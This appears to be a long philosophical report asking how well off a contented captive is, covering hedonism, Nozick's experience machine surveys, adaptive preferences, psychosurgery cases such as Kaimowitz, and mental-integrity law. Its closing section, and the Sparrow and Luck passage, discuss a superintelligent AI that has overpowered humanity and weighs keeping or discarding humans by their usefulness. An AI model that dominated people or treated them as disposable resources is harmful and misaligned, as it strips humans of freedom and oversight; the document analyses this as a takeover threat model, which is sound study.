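Whether a contented captive is badly off depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) divides the answers into three groups. Hedonists think the best life is the happiest one. Desire theorists think it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists think some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

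### The hedonist's case

Only the captive experiences her life, so if no moment of it feels bad to her, it is hard to say when she is harmed.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart drew on Olds and Milner's experiments with rats to imagine a man who does his full share of work, then goes home and stimulates his own brain for a few hours, with no bad after-effects. Smart was tempted to object that people were made for higher things, but he knew that evolution hadn't made them for anything. He thought a pure hedonist would have to call a society of such people satisfactory.

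Smart also explained why we hesitate to call this man happy. The man is contented and enjoys himself, but we don't want to become like him. We want other things, such as writing a book or getting into a cricket team. If we learned that we would be forced to live his life from tomorrow, we would be upset, even if we knew that we'd be perfectly satisfied once it began. On this account, our disgust comes from our own present wants and isn't evidence about the man's life.

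A hedonist could add that it is usually wise to distrust captives who seem content, because most of them have had reasons to pretend. This distrust misleads us only when we have assumed that the contentment is real. The same might be true of many people's dislike of breeding blind hens.

Hedonists don't have to approve of captivity, because the woman might have been happier free, or might have made other people happier. If neither is true, they have nothing to regret on her behalf.

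Smart saw that if a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, we should perhaps replace most people with sheep, and it's hard to see why we should stop before fish or beetles. Part of his answer to this problem was that contentment is only the absence of unsatisfied desires, whereas pleasure also requires satisfied ones. A stone has no unsatisfied desires, but it feels no pleasure. A heavily sedated captive may be more like the stone than like the man with the electrodes. Smart admitted that this distinction doesn't settle the matter, since a dog may want to catch a rat as intensely as a philosopher wants to understand the universe.

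Ordinary opinion gives hedonists some support. *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) reports experiments in which people's judgements about whether someone was happy, doing well or living a good life depended far more on that person's state of mind than on outside conditions. But *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (Kneer and Haybron, 2023) found that most people were much less willing to say that someone had a good life if that person had a bad character. People might therefore see a captive who cheerfully helped to catch other captives as happy, but not as having a good life.

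### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* includes his 1989 version, in which a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would stay in it for the rest of your life and forget that you had plugged in. Friendly aliens run the machines and everyone else can have one, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

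Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. If only feelings mattered to how well your life goes, you would have every selfish reason to plug in. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers concluded that contact with reality must be good for us in itself.

Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine, but not always for his reason. When Dan Weijers asked 79 first-year students about the 1974 version for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), 66 preferred reality. About a third of those who refused seemed to ignore the rules of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people.

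In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. In one version their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and in another they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Only 24 students received each version.

Weijers then tried to stop people's preference for the life they already had from affecting their answers. His students advised a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Cosker-Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality.

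| Scenario | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 version (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Already in the machine, reality is a prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Already in the machine, reality is wealth in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | About 80 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Cosker-Rowland) | 81 | 10% |

The Monaco result is the most striking because half the students chose to stay, even though they would have gained both pleasure and reality by leaving. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. He still defends this view in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), where he also mentions aversion to risk.

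Status quo bias probably explains only part of the reaction to Nozick's story. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 of the roughly 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the one about Boris to clearing up distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to neutralising the status quo. The last figure is uncertain because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance in an earlier run, where 60% of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger who had spent half their life in it and half outside it, compared with 48% of 93 for a stranger with an ordinary life.

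Staying put can also be reasonable. The philosopher Basil Smith thinks De Brigard's students may have wanted to keep the people and places they knew, according to *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019). Weijers's own later surveys fit this explanation. Of 140 Americans he recruited online, 42% said they would enter a machine that contained no other real people. Of another 101, who were told that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% said they would enter.

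The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Nozick's. Many people will give up reality for enough pleasure, but when pleasure is equal, nearly everyone in Cosker-Rowland's survey preferred reality. Cosker-Rowland argues that people value both but give pleasure more weight. Critics point out that the survey had no option for saying that the two lives were equally good. Cosker-Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said in their explanation that it made no difference. A better objection is that even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality when the pleasure is equal, in case they are wrong.

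Unlike someone in an experience machine, the woman at the workbench knows where she is, and the parts and people around her are real. A pill that changes only someone's mood is a closer comparison. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with such a pill, the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The woman's happiness seems wrong because it doesn't fit her situation, and people appear to mind such a mismatch less than being cut off from the world.

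People mind when pleasure replaces everything else. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, only 5.3% of participants thought it would be a good future if every sentient being were plugged into a machine that gave constant bliss and no other experiences. Participants may also have been making a moral judgement about what should happen to everyone, so their answers are a poor test of what is good for one person.

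### Desires that someone installed

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, so feeling good isn't enough. Someone who wants not to be deceived has a worse life if people deceive her, even if she never finds out. So the captive is badly off if she wants to be free. But if the controller has made her want only to sort parts, and gives her plenty to sort, she seems to be doing extremely well.

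Parfit uses an imaginary drug to show the problem. Someone injects you with it against your will, and from then on you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and you will never run out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fulfilling the desire adds 5 to your well-being each day and regret at being addicted subtracts 2. You gain 3 a day, or 30,000 over 10,000 days, so a theory that simply adds up fulfilled desires implies that the person who injected you has benefited you enormously.

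Parfit finds this implausible. He prefers theories that count only people's preferences about their lives as a whole, or about large parts of them. On these theories, the drug made your life worse because you would rather not have become an addict.

This protects the captive only if the controller leaves those larger preferences alone. A thorough controller could also make her glad, on reflection, to have the life she has. Parfit thinks that if someone would be mildly glad to have taken one option and very glad to have taken another, the second is better for them. By that rule, a controller could make captivity better for her than freedom by making her glad enough of it. Telling her all the facts wouldn't help, because she could know exactly what had happened and still approve.

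One response is to give priority to her earlier desires. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, describes a pill that makes a happy person abandon their goals, career and loved ones but raises their lifetime well-being. The author thinks taking the pill could still be worse for someone who would prefer not to.

This fits most people's reaction to the captive, but it can't be the whole answer. Growing up replaces most of a child's desires, and we don't usually think the child has lost out. Treatment for depression can give someone desires they didn't have before. And a captive bred to love sorting parts never had earlier desires to protect.

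### Getting used to a bad life

People can also lose their desires without anyone touching their brains. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Like the fox, people form adaptive preferences when they fit their wants to what they can get. Elster had in mind a process that people don't notice in themselves, and he distinguished it from deliberate manipulation by others, though a controller could benefit from both.

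The economist Amartya Sen argued against judging people's lives by how satisfied they are, because people adapt to deprivation. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen concluded that we should look at what people are able to do and be.

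Martha Nussbaum took a similar view in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water but felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it as wrong. She proposed a list of basic capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment, that every society should secure even for people who have learned not to ask for them.

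Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), worried about outsiders who use such arguments to dismiss what deprived people say they want. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may be keeping the goodwill of someone she depends on, which could be the best choice available to her, rather than acting on a belief that she deserves less. Khader thinks a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones.

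Rescuers should consider why a captive says she wants to stay. If she is afraid of withdrawal or has nowhere to go, she will probably change her mind as soon as someone offers treatment and a home. If she has merely got used to captivity, she might change her mind slowly as she tries other things.

If the controller had installed the wish to stay, she might never change her mind. Her preference would then be harder to classify by Khader's standard, which relies on people being able to reconsider. Rescuers would also face an uncomfortable choice between respecting a wish that her captor installed and altering her a second time.

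### Goods she might not miss

Objective-list theorists can say that the captive is missing something good even if she will never want it. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived, manipulated, or deprived of liberty or dignity.

Every kind of direct control in this report would manipulate captives and take away their liberty, but the kinds differ greatly in what else captives would lose.

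| Method | What the captive would probably lose | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward electrode | Family, friends and other interests, if craving crowds them out | Knowledge and skill |
| Heavy sedation | Thought, learning, activity and most company | Very little until the drug wears off |
| Surgery to reduce distress | Initiative, and far more after a lobotomy | Most other mental abilities after a cingulotomy |
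| Genes that reduce pain and anxiety | Some ability to protect herself | Work, family and understanding, as in Jo Cameron's case |
| Breeding for tameness | The choice of whether to have children and with whom | Affection and learning |

By this standard, the least harmful change would be one like Cameron's, and heavy sedation would be among the worst.

The usual objection is that it seems odd to call something good for a person who would never care about it. Some philosophers therefore let pleasure and other goods depend on each other. In Smart's rough analogy, the value of an experience for John Stuart Mill is like the product x × y × z, where x is how pleasant it is and y and z are its other good qualities, so an experience without pleasure has no value. For G. E. Moore it is more like (x + 1) × y × z, so an experience can be worth having without any pleasure.

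Suppose a controller doubles the pleasantness of a captive's experience from 4 to 8, but her understanding drops from 5 to 1. Counting only these two qualities, the value falls from 20 to 8 on Mill's formula and from 25 to 9 on Moore's. A hedonist would say the value had doubled.

### A kind master

So far the question has been how good the captive's life is for her. Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, asks whether anyone has unchecked power over her. On his account, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices without your having any control over how they do it, even if they never interfere. A horse whose rider lets it wander is still not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any time.

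Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a superintelligent AI that wished us well would leave us like the pets of a kind owner. He thinks we would not be free even if it asked what we wanted and acted on the answer, because people are free under a government only if they can ultimately overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He concludes that we have strong reason to stop research that might lead to one.

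Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that this argument also implies we should want God not to exist, because God could interfere in our choices and we couldn't overthrow God. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests dropping the premise that we should want to be as free as possible.

Luck compares two futures in which humanity becomes corrupt and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one, a friendly AI can't act against human interests, so the attack succeeds. In the other, the AI can act against them and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity. He also points to parents, who have power over their children that the children can't control. He thinks we should want the most freedom compatible with someone being able to step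 in when it is right to do so.

Luck's argument shows that the benefits of domination can outweigh its harms, but it hardly applies to the captive at the workbench. He defends only a master who leaves people as free as possible and interferes for the right reasons, and he isn't confident that even a friendly AI would do both. A controller that keeps people to sort parts doesn't leave them as free as possible or interfere for the right reasons, and the captives would have no way to check its reasons.

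Direct control creates a problem for one of Pettit's tests of domination. He suggests that people who aren't dominated can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow notes that this is evidence only if people understand their relationships accurately. If a controller removed a captive's fear, the captive might look straight into the controller's cameras and feel like an equal, while being as much in its power as before.

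Taking away a captive's wish to leave wouldn't free her either. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if freedom just meant that nothing frustrated your desires, you could free a prisoner by getting him to stop wanting to leave.

### Three captive lives

Three hypothetical women are held in the same building for the same number of years. The first is frightened. The controller hasn't altered her and seldom punishes her, but she dreads being punished. She understands her situation, has friends among the other captives and often thinks about escape. The second is sedated. She is calm and half asleep, and does very little. The third is eager. The controller has rewritten her motives so that she loves her work. She thinks clearly and is glad of the change.

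Here is one plausible way to rank them:

| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Eager | Sedated | Frightened |
| Desires she has now | Eager | Sedated | Frightened |
| Desires she had before capture | Frightened | Sedated | Eager |
| Objective list, with feelings counting for little | Frightened | Eager | Sedated |
| Freedom from domination | Frightened | Sedated | Eager |

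Judging the women by the desires they had before capture reverses the ranking. Each presumably wanted to keep her own mind as well as her liberty. The frightened woman still has those aims, and the sedated woman might recover them if the drug wore off, but the eager woman has given them up. If the women are judged by their freedom instead, they differ little, because all three are in the controller's power. The frightened woman ranks higher only because she can still object.

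Some of these rankings could easily change. If the frightened woman forgets her fear for most of the day and enjoys her friends' company, a hedonist might rank her above the sedated woman, who enjoys very little. People also differ in what they want from their experience. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. For someone like him, sedation could be worse than fear even if only states of mind matter.

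The objective-list ranking depends on how much feelings count. Suppose we give each woman invented scores, from −10 to 10 for her feelings and from 0 to 10 for the other goods in her life. The frightened woman gets −4 and 6, the sedated woman 1 and 1, and the eager woman 7 and 3. If both scores count equally, the totals are 2, 2 and 10. The frightened woman overtakes the eager one only if the other goods count more than about 3.7 times as much as feelings. If her fear is severe enough to score −9, they would have to count more than about 5.3 times as much. The exact thresholds depend on the invented scores, but anyone who prefers the frightened life has to think that understanding and agency are worth a great deal of misery.

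The eager woman scores higher than the sedated woman under any weighting of these scores. So if new motives and heavy sedation both really removed suffering, someone who cared about a captive's happiness, abilities and relationships would choose new motives. Someone who cared most about the captive's original aims might choose sedation, because she could wake up from it.

All of this assumes that the eager woman is the same person the controller captured. Some philosophers worry that even Nozick's machine would have to change people's memories so much that they would become different people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a refusal to accept the terms of the story, but a real controller wouldn't be bound by those terms. If the controller replaced nearly everything the woman cared about, she may have undergone something like death, and the happiness would belong to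 someone else. If it only made her enjoy sorting parts, and she still loved her daughter and remembered her home, she would clearly have survived, and she might still want to leave.

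## Is altering a captive's mind worse than punishing them?

The controller wrongs both the frightened woman and the eager one, since neither agreed to captivity. It is harder to say whether threatening someone is worse than altering her motives. Lawyers and philosophers have debated a similar choice for decades, because doctors and officials have proposed changing offenders' brains instead of punishing them, or in exchange for early release.

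### The patient who agreed to brain surgery

In *Violence and the Brain* (1970), the neurosurgeon Vernon Mark and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin discussed brain surgery as a treatment for violent behaviour. The next year, California's prison department sought money to operate on violent inmates but dropped the plan after a public outcry. American surgeons were then performing several hundred operations a year to change people's behaviour or emotions. According to *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, a legal note from the time, nobody challenged such an operation in court until 1973.

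The case concerned a state clinic in Detroit, where two doctors planned to compare surgery on the amygdala with a drug that suppresses male hormones as ways of controlling aggression in 24 detained men. They found only one suitable candidate for the surgery, Louis Smith. The state had charged Smith with murdering and raping a student nurse, then kept him in a hospital for more than 17 years without trying him. Smith signed a consent form, and two review committees approved the plan. Shortly before the doctors were going to put electrodes in Smith's brain, a lawyer called Gabe Kaimowitz heard about the plan, alerted a newspaper and sued.

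The state cut off the funding, and the court ordered Smith's release because his detention was unconstitutional. It then went on to decide whether someone in his position could have agreed to the surgery. The ruling, Wayne County Circuit Court's *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), was that he couldn't. Consent has to be competent, informed and voluntary, and the court found a problem with each:

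- Competence: the hospital had made nearly every important decision for Smith for 17 years. He testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted. The court thought that living this way weakens a person's ability to decide about something as drastic as brain surgery.
- Knowledge: doctors knew so little about the effects of the surgery that nobody could make an informed choice about it.
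- Voluntariness: Smith's release might depend on cooperating with the staff. They also controlled small things that mattered a great deal to him, such as having a lamp in his room or going on a picnic with his family. He had agreed partly to show that he was a cooperative patient.

The lack of knowledge would be a problem for a free patient too, but the other two problems came from captivity.

While waiting for the surgery, Smith told a member of one committee that he would want it even if he weren't locked up, provided tests showed it would help. After his release, he withdrew his consent. By then he had also been through a trial that examined the surgery's dangers, so freedom may not have been the only reason. But his change of mind suggests that captives can be wrong about what they would choose if free, even when they answer honestly.

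The court also argued that freedom of speech would mean little without the freedom to form ideas, which this surgery could impair. But its ruling covered only experimental surgery, and it allowed detained patients to consent to accepted brain operations. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977) sets out a national commission's advice that surgeons operate to change behaviour only for the sake of the patient's own health, with extra safeguards for prisoners. This advice would rule out surgery that only made a captive easier to manage.

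### If prison is allowed, why not a drug?

A captive's consent would be even less valid than Smith's, because no court could order the controller to release her. We therefore need to compare threats with brain changes when she has validly agreed to neither.

*Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention* (Douglas, 2014) starts from the common view that a state may imprison some offenders without their consent. Douglas imagines a decent prison that restricts where people can go and whom they can see, but is otherwise about as safe as life outside. Locking up an innocent person even there would violate their rights to free movement and association, so if offenders may be locked up, committing a crime must weaken those rights. Douglas asks why it wouldn't also weaken the right not to be injected with a drug.

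Anyone who accepts prison but rejects forced injections has to explain why the right against an injection is harder to lose than the right against imprisonment. Douglas considers three explanations and finds none convincing.

The first is intuition. Suppose Jill and Jane each carry a new strain of Ebola that could kill many people. The only way to stop Jill from spreading it is to quarantine her for three months, and the only way to stop Jane is to inject her with a safe drug. Both refuse. If the right against an injection were stronger than the right against confinement, injecting Jane should require a worse threat to public health than confining Jill, but Douglas doesn't find this obvious.

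Prison damages relationships and ends careers, while many drugs have only minor side effects, so another explanation, that forced injections do more harm, is doubtful. Shaw (2022), in *Neuroscience, Criminal Sentencing, and Human Rights*, cites a study of 24 high-income countries in which male prisoners died by suicide at three times the rate of other men, and female prisoners at nine times the rate of other women. Some of that difference may exist because prisoners were already at higher risk when they arrived.

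The last explanation is that drugs threaten a person's ability to think and choose. Douglas replies that confinement can do this too. *The Right to Personal Integrity* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2025) cites recent studies in which some of the prisoners' mental abilities had declined after three or four months in prison.

Critics have looked for cases where one of the two rights matters more than the other. Elizabeth Shaw imagines Joe, who lives in a remote cottage and has a condition that makes him black out at the wheel. The authorities could ban him from driving, which would cut him off from his friends, or forcibly inject him with a drug that prevents the blackouts. She thinks the ban is better. In *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity* (2016), Douglas agrees about Joe but points out that losing the use of a car is much less serious than going to prison.

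Shaw also cites a study of Swiss psychiatric patients, who tended to prefer seclusion or physical restraint to forced treatment. This is some of the only evidence from people who had faced both. But Douglas notes that the patients were in hospital in 1981, when the drugs were less safe, and that seclusion takes less freedom from someone already in a closed ward.

Barn (2016), in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as ‘Criminal Rehabilitation’?*, reverses Douglas's argument by imagining a drug that makes a released offender sleep from six in the evening until six in the morning, so that he can't go back to his old life of gangs and drugs at night. Barn thinks that if accepting prison means accepting this drug, we should have doubts about prison. Douglas replies that the drug interferes with the offender's mind and stops him from acting at all, whereas his own argument was only about the right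 to control one's body.

Even if Douglas is right, his argument can't excuse a controller, because it depends on offenders losing some protection by committing crimes, and captive humans may not have committed any. But it casts doubt on the assumption that interfering with someone's body is always worse than locking them up.

### A right to one's own mind

Douglas thinks the most promising objection to forced treatment is that it violates mental integrity. In 2014 he was unsure whether people had a right against such interference. He has since argued for one with Forsberg and Savulescu in *An Intuitive Argument for a Moral Right Against Mental Interference* (2026).

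The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued for a similar right in 2014. They reasoned that if people own their bodies, they have an even better claim to own their minds, because the mind is more central to who they are. They also distinguished direct changes to the brain from indirect influences through the senses. People can usually notice, question and reject an attempt to persuade them, but they can't do this with the effects of a drug or an electrode. Jared Craig also thinks the best arguments against forced brain interventions rest on mental integrity rather than bodily integrity.

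On this view, a painless change can still be a serious wrong. If a controller secretly gave a miserable captive an antidepressant, she might be much better off by a hedonist's standard, but the controller would have altered her mind without asking her.

One objection is that influences through the senses often escape our control too. Advertisements can work without our noticing, and the philosopher Neil Levy argues that indirect influences have caused far more injustice than direct ones. Another objection is that a right to mental integrity would forbid too much. A loved one who sincerely tells you that you're a disappointment may hurt you badly, but hasn't violated your rights. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel add that more familiar rights already cover the cases that matter. *In defence of mental integrity* (Aas, 2025) responds to both of their criticisms.

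Ligthart and colleagues suggest that the right should cover any significant change to a person's mind that someone else makes without consent, whether directly or indirectly. Such a change might still be justified, but a direct one would need stronger reasons because it leaves the person less control. This seems more sensible than a rule under which every drug violates the right and propaganda never does.

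Some philosophers defend prison by saying that it damages minds only as a side effect, whereas a brain intervention changes the mind on purpose. Shaw doubts that this makes much difference when the damage is equally severe. The defense wouldn't apply to a controller that used threats anyway, because threats work by making people afraid, so the controller would cause the frightened woman's dread as deliberately as the eager woman's enthusiasm.

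The right to mental integrity may also limit what a controller can punish. *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (Mendlow, 2018) argues that a state may punish something only if the state would be entitled to stop it by direct force. Since a state may not forcibly change people's thoughts, it may not punish them for those thoughts either. If this is right, a controller that had no right to erase a captive's wish to escape would also have no right to punish her for having it.

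### Changes that can't be undone

The Detroit court was especially worried about surgery because destroyed brain cells don't grow back. By this standard, a drug that wears off is less serious than an operation, and an electrode that a doctor can switch off is probably in between. But a prisoner can't get back ten years spent in prison either, so permanence alone can't make altering someone worse than punishing them.

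More importantly, a prisoner usually still wants to be free, but a captive whose motives the controller has changed may not want the old ones back.

Altering a captive's mind makes mistakes harder to notice than punishing her does. A captive punished unfairly can protest, and a controller willing to listen could correct the error. If the controller had instead mistakenly made her love a task that was ruining her health, she might defend the mistake.

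### Whose motives are they?

Suppose the eager woman says she works because she wants to. Alfred Mele, a philosopher who studies free will, describes a similar case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who developed her devotion to the subject on her own. Beth is equally talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her life, she approves of it.

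Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in her devotion to philosophy but Beth, who was brainwashed into the same devotion, isn't. They have the same values, so the difference must lie in their histories. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to judge and shape her own values, and she can't now get rid of the new ones. Her approval of the new values does little to show that she is autonomous, because she is using those same values to judge them.

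Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, disagreed. He thought that if people fully identify with their motives, it doesn't matter where the motives came from. On his view, Beth's work is as much her own as Ann's is. An advantage of this view is that people's motives can be their own even though nobody chooses their parents or early upbringing. But it also means that if a controller altered a captive thoroughly enough, the captive's obedience would be her own.

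Captives bred for their work are a harder case for Mele, because they never had other values to bypass. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), he imagines a goddess who designs a human embryo because she knows it will grow into a man who does a particular thing thirty years later. The man, Ernie, grows up normally and makes up his own mind, in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. If he isn't free, it's hard to say why anyone else in that world would be. Mele leaves the question open.

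Derk Pereboom uses a series of cases to argue that nobody in such a world deserves blame. In each one, Professor Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists directly manipulate Plum's brain so that he reasons selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists program him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. His family and community train him to reason this way when he is too young to resist.
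4. He grows up normally, but earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything he does.

In every case, Plum accepts the desires he acts on, and he could respond to different reasons in different circumstances. Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly isn't to blame in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him blameworthy. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't to blame in the last, ordinary case either. Michael McKenna replies that we can reverse the argument. If Plum seems responsible in the ordinary case, perhaps he is also responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him.

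Neither conclusion gives us a special reason to say that the eager woman's motives aren't hers. If Pereboom is right, nobody is free in the sense that blame requires, so in that sense she is no less free than her neighbours. If McKenna is right, she may be responsible for what she does despite the manipulation. Mele's account supports the objection to altering her much better, because it explains how she could lose something her neighbours still have.

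It also suggests that altering people can be wrong in different ways. If the controller overrides someone's values, she loses authority over her own life. Someone designed from birth to obey may lose nothing, but another agent has still chosen her deepest wants to suit its own purposes.

### Does a threat show more respect?

Shaw has argued that forcibly injecting someone with a mind-altering drug shows a kind of disrespect that flogging doesn't. Flogging engages the offender's existing agency, by giving him a reason not to reoffend or by responding to his choice to do wrong. Forcing a drug on him treats his moral motivation as a fault that someone else needs to fix.

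C. S. Lewis argued in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949) that curing people against their will treats them like small children or domestic animals, whereas punishing them because they deserve it treats them as responsible human beings. But Lewis was defending deserved punishment, and the frightened woman has done nothing to deserve punishment. The German philosopher Hegel thought that threats also treat people like animals, and compared ruling by threats to raising a stick to a dog.

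Douglas replies to Shaw that flogging is disrespectful because it deliberately inflicts pain. He adds that if someone's moral motivation really is badly deficient, saying so may be honest. That may be a fair reply about a murderer, but it is weak when the supposed deficiency is a captive's wish to leave.

A threat does leave a captive some room to refuse. In the earlier arithmetic, a threatened punishment of 22.2 was just enough to make someone do a task that burdened her by 10. Suppose the controller orders the frightened woman to help capture other people, which would burden her by 100. She can expect to lose about 101 by obeying and only 11 by refusing, so she refuses. The controller would have to threaten about 222 to make her obey. If it had instead made the eager woman want to do whatever it ordered, she would help capture them.

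But the controller could raise the threat until she gave in. Under severe enough torture, people may stop weighing reasons and say or do anything to end it. And a change to someone's mind can leave most of her judgement intact. If the eager woman only came to enjoy sorting parts, she could still refuse to help with the kidnapping.

Threatening a captive isn't always more respectful than painlessly altering her mind. A mild threat leaves more of her judgement intact than a complete rewriting of her values does, but a small change to how much she enjoys her work may leave more of it intact than torture does. Even when the threat is more respectful, she might reasonably prefer the alteration, because someone who has spent years in terror may care more about not being afraid than about being respected.

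### What the law allows

Existing law doesn't give people in custody an absolute right to keep their minds unaltered. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state may force a prisoner with a serious mental illness to take antipsychotics if he is dangerous to himself or others and the treatment is in his medical interest. A panel of prison staff who aren't currently treating him can make the decision, without a judge. The ruling doesn't permit forcibly drugging a healthy prisoner just to make him easier to manage.

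*Sell v. United States* (2003) concerned a dentist charged with fraud who was too ill to stand trial. The Court said the government may force a defendant to take drugs to make him fit for trial, but only if an important public interest is at stake and no milder method is likely to succeed. The drugs must also be medically appropriate, likely to work, and unlikely to have side effects that would make the trial unfair.

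Both rulings depend on a medical purpose, which leaves room for abuse. The nursing homes that wrongly diagnosed residents with schizophrenia show how a diagnosis can make drugs look justified. Courts can also define a prisoner's medical interest very narrowly. In 2003 a federal appeals court allowed Arkansas to keep forcing a death row prisoner to take antipsychotics, even though the drugs made him sane enough to execute.

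Surgery has stronger protection in some places. In *Aden v. Younger*, the California Court of Appeal considered a law that gave patients, including those detained against their will, a right to refuse surgery intended to change their behaviour. The head of the hospital couldn't overrule them.

States can also alter offenders' minds by making release depend on treatment. California authorises testosterone-lowering drugs for some people who commit sexual offences against children under 13. Shaw notes that other places make such drugs voluntary, require them as a condition of parole or offer them in exchange for early release. An offender who accepts may want the treatment, but also faces much the same pressure that worried the court in Smith's case. By contrast, *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* argues that offenders have a moral right to be offered brain interventions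 that could help them.

Ligthart and colleagues think that implanting electrodes in a prisoner's brain without valid consent would almost certainly breach Europe's absolute ban on inhuman or degrading treatment, but that courts might allow milder methods, such as passing a weak current through the scalp, to prevent murder, rape or other serious crimes. Kirchmair (2019), however, argues in *Objections to Coercive Neurocorrectives for Criminal Offenders* that forced brain interventions on offenders would breach the ban. European law also absolutely protects freedom of thought, but lawyers disagree about whether "thought" includes every passing idea or only important beliefs. Changing someone's empathy or impulsiveness might not count as changing a thought.

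Newer "neurorights" laws protect prisoners less than the name suggests. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that new technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and to give special protection to brain activity and data about it. The amendment leaves the detailed conditions to later legislation. In 2024 Colorado and California extended their consumer privacy laws to nervous system data. These state laws limit what companies can do with the data but don't stop a prison from changing an inmate's brain.

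In November 2025 the 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It is non-binding guidance that countries can use when making their own policies (UN News, 2025). According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, the recommendation is for states to ban any direct or indirect pressure on people to use neurotechnology for enhancement, as well as enhancements that undermine dignity or identity.

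A prison that offered early release in return for a brain implant would clearly be pressuring inmates. But it could say that the implant was a treatment for aggression, not an enhancement, and the ban on pressuring people to use enhancements might then not apply.

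## What an AI that kept humans would choose

No court could restrain an AI that had already overpowered the people who enforce court rulings. How it treated captive humans would depend mostly on why it kept them, and it might not keep any.

### Would people still be useful?

In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to horses after the invention of the car. The horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. A few horses stayed useful, and others survived because people were fond of them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans would survive a superintelligence only if they stayed useful to it or it cared about them.

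They expect neither, because an AI with advanced technology could always get more out of our matter and energy by rearranging them into something else, and companies racing to build superintelligence are unlikely to make one that cares about us even slightly.

People could be good at their jobs and still not be worth keeping for an AI. Suppose someone packs 10 boxes a day, but the food, space and energy that keep them alive could instead support machines that pack 50. The AI would then lose 40 boxes a day for every person it keeps.

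Economists often reply that, by the principle of comparative advantage, even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by leaving dull work to them, because its time is worth more elsewhere. But this assumes that people keep the resources they live on. An AI that could take those resources would weigh supporting human workers against other uses for them. *on comparative advantage and agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the principle doesn't guarantee enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level.

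Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a hostile AI would win, or what people would do before one existed. These are good objections to their confidence that AI will kill everyone, but they mostly concern whether a hostile AI would take over. Someone could accept all three and still doubt that one that did would have any use for us.

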